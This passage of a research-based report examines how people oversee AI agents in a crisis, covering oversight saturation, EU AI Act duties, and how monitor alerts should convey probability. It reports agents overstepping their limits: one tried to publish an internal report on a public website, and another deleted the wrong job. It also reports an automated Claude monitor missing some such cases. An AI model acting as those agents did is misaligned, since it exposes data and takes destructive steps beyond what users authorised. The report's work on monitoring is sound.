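Overseers of agents have fewer protocols to fall back on because agents fail in unusual ways. One of Anthropic's agents, unable to upload a report to an internal drive, tried to publish it on a public website. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another that was told to "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Whether such failures make people more rigid probably depends on how familiar they look. A failure that resembles an old one encourages people to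 reuse the old remedy, while a completely unfamiliar one may leave them inactive, like the fire chiefs at the burning pumping station. Nobody seems to have tested this on overseers of AI.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more work than people can review, and argues that people then approve it reflexively. The paper includes no experiment of its own. The closest evidence comes from the Navy's simulations, in which officers tracking many aircraft and ships at once erred mostly by failing to act. An overseer with a dozen agents would probably keep their first explanation for each one because they wouldn't have time to revisit it. But if eleven agents behave alike and the twelfth doesn't, the overseer may notice the contrast and ask a question that someone overseeing a single agent would never ask.

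**The tool that reports on an AI agent may share the agent's flaws.** It may run on a model closely related to the agent's, whereas a ship's radar has nothing in common with the aircraft it tracks. Anthropic's automated check, for example, is a Claude model that reviews a Claude agent. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it. In an early test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

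The agents in those cases had also overestimated what their users had authorised. The shared error may not have a common cause, since an unrelated model or a person might have misread the same vague instruction. But overseers should worry about such overlap. If the engineer's tool and the agent both mistake last week's approval for permission to delete tonight's records, their agreement is no evidence that the deletion was authorised. It may still make the engineer more confident, as a robot's random agreement did for Holbrook's participants. The effect on rigidity is therefore plausible but untested.

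### Who may order a stop

Threat-rigidity theory predicts that control moves upwards in a crisis. Ambulance clinicians describe a milder response, in which they ask a partner for advice first and turn to a supervisor if the partner can't help. Both juniors and seniors in Driskell and Salas's experiment similarly looked for advice.

Authority can still end up with someone who knows less. One clinician in a remote area wanted to call a helicopter for a critically ill patient, but a paramedic who had not yet reached the scene said no. They had no direct contact, so a third person relayed the findings. The clinician blamed poor communication and a lack of trust. This is one side of one dispute, but the same thing could easily happen to an engineer who has read the logs and must convince a manager who has only seen the alert.

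With AI agents, who may intervene depends on the kind of intervention. Developers can usually halt an agent they started themselves, but one developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had to ask another team to set up the agents and didn't choose the model. Administrators can lock the approval settings for a whole company. Rolling back a release affects every customer, so it is more likely to need a manager's consent. The studies of overseers didn't follow any organisation through an incident, so they can't show whether decisions move up to more senior people during one.

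If it does, the delay matters most for the steps that must come first. A company could let whoever is on duty pause any agent without asking, and require a second person only for actions that are hard to undo, such as restoring a backup. Then, if decisions moved up the hierarchy, the drastic steps would slow down but pausing an agent would not.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can, where appropriate and proportionate, understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. For systems that identify people remotely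 from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but amendments made that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that maintains a customer database would probably not count as high-risk, so the engineer's employer may never have to comply with Article 14.

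*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) objects that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but mostly leave out whether they realistically can do it at each decision. The duty on automation bias is open to this criticism. Awareness alone did not stop one user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues from accepting unchecked work, which the user called "more of a discipline problem". In the programming experiment, most people missed the hidden defects even though they had been told that passing the tests proved little.

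The duty to provide a way to stop the system is more concrete, and as worded it requires more than a button. Yue needed a control that worked from where she was, and the engineer needs one that won't leave a deletion job half finished and the customer tables locked, because fear of that outcome is a good reason to hesitate.

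## How should an AI system show uncertainty to someone with minutes to act?

An alert should show how often alerts like it are correct, because an overseer can weigh that figure directly against the downsides of acting. In one experiment, people made better use of this kind of figure than of a detection rate, which is easy to misread. Pilots who saw a decision aid's confidence change during a flight were more willing to reverse a response that wasn't working. Alarms with several levels helped mainly by reducing needless actions and did little to prevent missed emergencies.

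These experiments varied what people saw. Some gave everyone only a few seconds to respond, but none compared stressed people with calm ones.

### What a confidence figure refers to

Suppose a company runs its AI agents 10,000 times, and 10 of the runs are harmful. An automated monitor flags 9 of the 10. It also wrongly flags about 1% of the harmless runs, or roughly 100. The engineer on duty therefore gets 109 alerts, of which 9 are right:

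9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

The company could describe the same monitor with any of three figures.

| What the figure measures | Calculation | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs that the monitor flags | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Runs that the monitor classifies correctly | 9,899 of 10,000 | 99% |
| Alerts that are right | 9 of 109 | 8% |

An engineer who reads "catches 90% of harmful runs" at 2:10 a.m. may think there is a 90% chance that the agent is doing harm. This mistake, which psychologists call base-rate neglect, comes from ignoring how rare harmful runs are. The 99% figure doesn't help either, because a monitor that never raised an alert would classify 99.9% of runs correctly.

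Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested which measure of a detector's reliability people use best. Sixty students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred while checking drone photos for a threat (a person), with help from an imperfect detector. Each trial lasted ten seconds, and they could see only one of the two tasks at a time. One group knew how often the detector was right overall. Another knew how often it was right when it gave an alert and when it stayed silent. The third knew the share of threats it caught and the share of harmless images on which it stayed silent. Everyone practised calculating the figures their group was given, but nobody knew that 30% of trials contained a threat.

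When the less reliable of two detectors was silent, it was right 92% of the time, so people had little reason to check the photos. Those who knew how often it was right when silent left the photos unchecked in 84% of these trials, compared with 47% for those who knew its overall accuracy and 38% for those who knew its hit rate. The hit-rate group's extra checks lowered their scores on the joystick task. The groups did not differ in how accurately they detected threats or how often they accepted an alert without checking it. Knowing how often the detector was right when silent helped people decide where to direct their attention, but it remains unclear whether it would help them judge an alert.

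The researchers gave percentages, but they cite earlier work in which people reasoned more accurately with counts, such as "9 of 109 alerts".

The engineer can refine the 8% estimate with a second check, such as looking up the agent's latest login in a record that the agent can't edit. Suppose an unusual login appears in 50% of harmful runs and 10% of harmless ones, making it five times as likely in a harmful run. An unusual login then raises the odds of harm from 9:100 to 45:100, a probability of 45/145, or about 31%. A normal login lowers the probability to about 5%, so it does not rule out harm.

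The factor of five applies only if the check is independent of the monitor. If both relied on the same faulty log, the probability would stay close to 8%. The engineer also shouldn't count the missing records as new evidence, because they set off the alert and are already included in the 8%.

### When to stop the agent

An alert that is probably false can still justify stopping the agent. Stopping is worthwhile on average when

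p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability that the run is harmful, H is the harm that stopping would avoid, and C is the cost of a needless stop. With 9 right alerts for every 100 wrong ones, H must be more than 100/9, or about 11, times as large as C. After an unusual login, it need only be 100/45, or about 2.2, times as large.

The answer therefore depends on the action as well as the alert. The table uses invented costs and assumes that any of the three actions would prevent $10,000 of harm.

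| Action | Cost if needless | Probability of harm required | Justified at 8%? | Justified at 31%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | $200 | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Cut off its access | $2,000 | 17% | No | Yes |
| Take the service offline | $8,000 | 44% | No | No |

Pausing the agent at all 109 alerts would cost $20,000 in needless pauses and prevent $90,000 of harm. It would also reduce the harm done during further checks. The agent has deleted 4,000 records in six minutes, so if it kept running, it would delete about 1,300 more during a two-minute check. After a pause, the more drastic actions can prevent only the harm that the pause doesn't, so they need stronger evidence than the table suggests.

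The 8% is an estimate based on nine right alerts out of 109, and the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Throughout that range, pausing is justified but cutting off access is not, so showing the range would not change the engineer's decision. A range is worth showing when the best action changes within it.

An alert that reads "low confidence" could mean that harm is unlikely or that the monitor has little evidence, and the engineer should respond differently to each. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser separate the probability that a judgment is true from the confidence analysts have in reaching it, and note that analysts and decision makers often struggle to define that confidence. An 8% estimate based on a year of alerts and an 8% guess about a newly installed agent justify the same action now, but one new fact should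 change the guess much more.

### Confidence in the case at hand

Some systems can estimate how likely they are to be right about a particular case and update the estimate as the case develops. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested showing such estimates to instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each of the 30 pilots flew 28 approaches with an aid that helped detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence.

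Pilots with the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it didn't work, which is a more direct measure of rigidity than most experiments on machine advice use.

It isn't clear why the updates helped. A drop in the aid's confidence level may have made pilots doubt its diagnosis, or any change in the display may have drawn their attention back to the problem.

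A confidence figure can also make people raise more false alarms. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, a 2009 experiment, Spain and Bliss showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then gave its confidence that the image contained an enemy target. When the image was clear and contained no target, students reported one 63% of the time if the aid was 75% confident, 26% if it was 25% confident, and 36% without the aid. Spain and Bliss compare the increase in false alarms to automation bias.

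Students' false-alarm rate was much higher when the aid was 75% confident than when it was 25% confident, but much of this difference may have been sensible. The aid's confidence was accurate, since 75% of the images it rated at 75% contained a target, and people need less evidence to report something that is probably there. The higher rate also didn't produce more false alarms. Of each 24 images rated at 75%, only six had no target, and students falsely reported one in about four of them. Of each 24 rated at 25%, 18 had no target, and students falsely reported one in about five.

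The aid's reputation also affected students' responses, which was less sensible because the stated confidence meant the same thing regardless of reputation. When the images were blurred and the aid reported 50% confidence, students raised false alarms 68% of the time if the researchers had described the aid as an expert system and 58% if they had described it as obsolete. A company that advertises its monitor as highly advanced could lead engineers to read more into "50%" than they should.

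### Numbers or words

"Possible intruder" is quicker to read than a probability, but people may disagree about what "possible" means. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues built scales of probability words from evidence about how people interpret them. People understood these scales better than the official ones used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and by US and British intelligence bodies. A company that prefers words could likewise find out how its own engineers interpret each word.

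Even a well-chosen word covers a range of probabilities. If "unlikely" can mean anything from 5% to 20%, and cutting off the agent's access is worthwhile only above 17%, the engineer can't tell from the word whether to do it.

Numerical probabilities may also discourage hasty escalation. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments in which national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information. This would help an engineer who is about to take the whole service offline. But it would do harm if the engineer looked for more information while the agent was still deleting records, which is another reason to pause the agent first.

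Using numbers made the professionals more overconfident when they estimated probabilities themselves, especially those who were least accurate. If a display has engineers enter their own judgment before it shows the AI's output, it might therefore be better to have them enter the most likely cause than a percentage.

Parmar (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions*, studied numerical probabilities in a task closer to an overseer's. Participants used a weather radar image to judge whether flight routes were safe. Some also saw the probability that a route would come within 20 nautical miles of dangerous weather in the next 45 minutes. Those participants made better decisions than people with only the radar image, and more accurate probabilities helped more.

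More detail doesn't necessarily have the same effect. Parmar describes a 2004 study by Beringer and Ball in which pilots with sharper radar images looked at them for longer and were more likely to keep flying in worsening weather, because they believed they could find a way around the storms. An engineer with a minute-by-minute chart of deletions might similarly spend time studying it and overestimate how well they understand the agent. The probability of harm is quicker to read and more relevant to the decision.

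### Lists of possible answers

A tool can also list every answer it can't rule out. Conformal prediction is a method for making such lists include the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. The tool scores how well each possible answer fits the evidence and lists those that meet a cutoff. It sets the cutoff using past cases, so that 90% of the right answers in those cases meet it. The list may have one answer in an easy case and five in a hard one.

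In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial of lists of possible answers that grow longer when the tool is unsure. People were more accurate with these lists than with fixed-length lists that included the right answer equally often. The varying length presumably helps people see which cases need more thought.

It is less clear that such a list is better than a probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no single best way for a person to use such a list, and that researchers lack a clear account of its advantages over other displays. If the engineer's list reads "intruder, faulty script, approved job", it doesn't show whether an intruder is 5% or 60% likely, so the engineer can't apply the stopping rule.

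The guarantee also usually holds only on average, so it can fail for rare harms. In the invented case, a tool that listed "harmless" as the only answer for all 10,000 runs would be right 99.9% of the time while missing every harmful run. A company would need to set a separate guarantee for harmful runs, which would make many lists longer because the tool would have to include "harmful" whenever it couldn't rule it out.

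### Graded alarms

An alarm with several levels shows a rough probability that people can read at a glance. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested three alarm systems on 44 students playing the operators of a chemical plant. The students did arithmetic while the system checked containers for faults. They had five seconds to decide whether to repair a container, based only on the alarm. After a practice session, the researchers told them how often each kind of alarm was right.

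| Alarm system | Colour | How often the alarm was right | Alarms that people acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

People matched their responses closely to the alarms' reliability, even when they had only five seconds. The table's figures imply about 22 needless repairs with one alarm level, 10 with two and 9 with three. The number of missed faults did not differ significantly. With three levels, people ignored almost every yellow alarm, although about six of the 34 signalled a real fault.

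Ignoring them was reasonable in this game, where players lost two points for either a missed fault or a needless repair. When the two errors are equally bad, acting is worthwhile only if the alarm is more likely right than wrong. For the engineer, wrongly letting the agent run is much worse than pausing it needlessly, so pausing is worthwhile even if the alert has only a 2% chance of being right. An alert that is right 8% of the time would be yellow or paler on this scale, and an engineer who had learned to ignore yellow would let the agent run. The colour should therefore depend on how much harm is at stake as well as how likely it is.

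Having fewer weak alarms may help people more than the extra levels do. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, added a single-level alarm that went off only on stronger evidence. People missed the fewest faults with this alarm, although the alarm itself missed more faults than the others did. They presumably took it more seriously because it was wrong less often when it went off. This might not carry over to AI agents, where harmful runs are so rare that even a strict alarm may usually be wrong.

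Extra levels may even do harm when an aid is very reliable. In an experiment reported in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), graduate students had nine seconds to check each X-ray image of a bag. The graded aid added "warning" and "possible safe" to the usual "danger" and "safe". When the aid was right 90% of the time, students using the graded version had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.87, whereas following the aid without looking would have given 2.56. Students using the simpler version did about 11% better than the aid alone. The hedged messages may have led students to overrule an aid that was better than they were. The experiment had only six students at each level of reliability, so it needs repeating.

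Graded alarms seem to work best when people can look at the evidence too. Wiczorek and Manzey's *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* reports another 2014 experiment, in which some participants could check alarms against the raw data. Checking improved their responses to both single-level and graded alarms. With single-level alarms, it also made them worse at their other task, probably because they couldn't tell which alarms were worth checking.

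### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI tool could withhold its advice when it is too uncertain to be useful. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They had 455 online participants make eight financial decisions without time pressure. About half received AI advice on every decision, while the rest saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four. The researchers then measured how often people changed their answer to match the AI's advice on the last two decisions, where everyone received advice.

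| How people rated their financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Self-rated experts were more willing to accept advice when the AI could abstain. Other participants were slightly less willing, but that difference could be chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think the experts were more willing because they had less advice to reconcile with their own judgment. But in the group without abstentions, the AI instead recommended an alternative that was no better than the other good option. The difference may therefore reflect experts' reactions to this pointless advice rather than to abstention.

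The advice was always correct, so accepting more of it was always good. The researchers had told people that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but they chose at random when it would withhold advice. People may therefore trust a tool more because it sometimes withholds advice, even if the advice it gives is no better. That added trust might help an experienced engineer who tends to dismiss alerts, but it could also make a wrong alert more convincing.

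When a monitor abstains, an engineer will naturally take its silence to mean that all is well, a danger that doesn't arise in financial advice. If the monitor can't assess an agent because part of its log is missing, the display should show this and recommend the same pause as for a weak alarm. Participants in this experiment never had to judge whether a lack of advice meant that there was no problem.

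### Will people weigh confidence in an emergency?

Pilots have told researchers that during an emergency they don't want to work out how far to trust a tool. Stress also impairs working memory, which people need for arithmetic. Confidence figures might therefore be useless in emergencies, when they matter most.

The experiments suggest that people can use a system's stated confidence when they have little time, if it is presented simply. The chemical-plant students did so in five seconds while doing arithmetic, and McGuirl and Sarter's pilots did so while flying an aircraft. Brief training might also help. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. But that training concerned the officials' own judgments, and they were not in a crisis.

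Other displays did slow people down or change their decisions in doubtful ways. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that strongly persuasive explanations made people respond much more slowly without making them more accurate. The researchers timed responses only after the whole explanation had appeared on the screen, so the full delay was even longer. People were best at following correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones when they saw no explanation.

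In *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making*, researchers tracked the gaze of 81 people near a volcano in New Zealand as they read maps of an imaginary eruption. Maps from the early stages, when more was uncertain, took more mental effort to read. Compared with maps that outlined each hazard separately, maps that shaded the danger from low to high could make the threat seem greater and lead to more cautious decisions under pressure. Caution is a good response to an eruption, but if shading had the same effect on the engineer, it could lead to needless shutdowns.

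Uncertain alarms may also add to stress. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*, a study of nuclear plant operators, describes how false alarms can hide the alarms that matter and make operators more anxious, because they have to judge whether each alarm is real. An engineer who gets 100 false alerts for every nine real ones would have the same problem.

A company can avoid much of this difficulty by applying the stopping rule in advance. It knows roughly what it loses by pausing and how often its alerts are right, so it can decide that every alert of this kind justifies a pause. The engineer then has to weigh confidence only before the more drastic steps, when the agent has already been stopped. It is unknown whether a frightened person can do even that. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*,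 reviewed six studies and called for tests of confidence displays under realistic stressors.

### One alert, from first message to update

The table shows an alert for the invented case and labels the evidence for each feature. Researchers have tested the features marked "experiment" on people. For those marked "analogy", they have tested something similar, and those marked "reasoning" rest on argument alone. The tests took place in other kinds of work, and none tested the features together.

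| Part of the alert | Message at 2:10 a.m. | Support |
|---|---|---|
| What is known | The agent has deleted 4,000 customer records since 2:04. It is normally idle at this hour. | Experiment |
| How often such alerts are right | Of 100 alerts like this, about 8 turn out to be harmful. | Experiment |
| Holding action | Pause the agent now. You can resume it without losing work. | Reasoning |
| Main rival explanation | The commands match a clean-up job approved last week. | Analogy |
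| What would change the assessment | An unusual login would point to an intruder. Approval for tonight's deletions would point to the clean-up job. | Analogy |

The alert takes about half a minute to read, but the engineer can pause the agent after the first three lines. It begins with a description because wrong descriptions did less harm than wrong commands in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment with pilots. The only step it commands is the pause, which is cheap to reverse. The company would have to make sure of that, since a pause that left customer tables locked could cost far more than $200.

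The figure of 8 in 100 follows from Du and colleagues' finding that people do better when they know how often a system's output is right. The support is only partial, because their clearest results were for times when the system gave no alert rather than times when it gave one.

The closest precedent for the rival explanation is the Navy display that listed evidence for and against a threat, but researchers did not test that display separately from the rest of the aid. With the chance of an intruder at 8%, the rival explanation is more likely. The alert must still mention the intruder because that possibility justifies the pause. The alert's last line draws on Wiczorek and Manzey's finding that people respond better when they can check an alarm against the data, though their study did not test a message that specified which facts to look for.

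At 2:12 the login check comes back, and a new message appears above the old one:

*Changed at 2:12. Chance of harm up from 8 in 100 to 31 in 100. The agent's last login came from an address it has never used. Consider cutting off its access. Not yet known: whether anyone approved tonight's deletions.*

McGuirl and Sarter's study of pilots supports the notice by analogy, since the pilots saw continual updates rather than a single announcement. Without a notice, people may also adjust too slowly. Marusich, Files and colleagues, in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, conclude from earlier research that people's trust can lag well behind changes in a system's reliability. They also cite recent work in which cues helped people who relied on a system too much or too little. Fike and colleagues describe an experiment in which, after an AI made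 errors, people's reliance on it fell less than their stated trust. An engineer who says that the first assessment was wrong may therefore still act on it.

Both messages use numbers out of 100 so the engineer can compare them at a glance, and the first message stays visible to show what changed. These choices are based only on reasoning.

The display should announce good news as prominently as bad news. Suppose the manager confirms at 2:20 that they approved tonight's deletions, and that this confirmation is 50 times more likely if the run is harmless than if it is harmful. The odds of harm fall from 45:100 to 45:5,000, a probability of slightly under 1%. This is below the 2% that justified the pause, so the notice should recommend restoring the agent's access and letting it continue. An engineer who has spent ten minutes treating the agent as hijacked may find it harder to restore access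 than it was to stop the agent.
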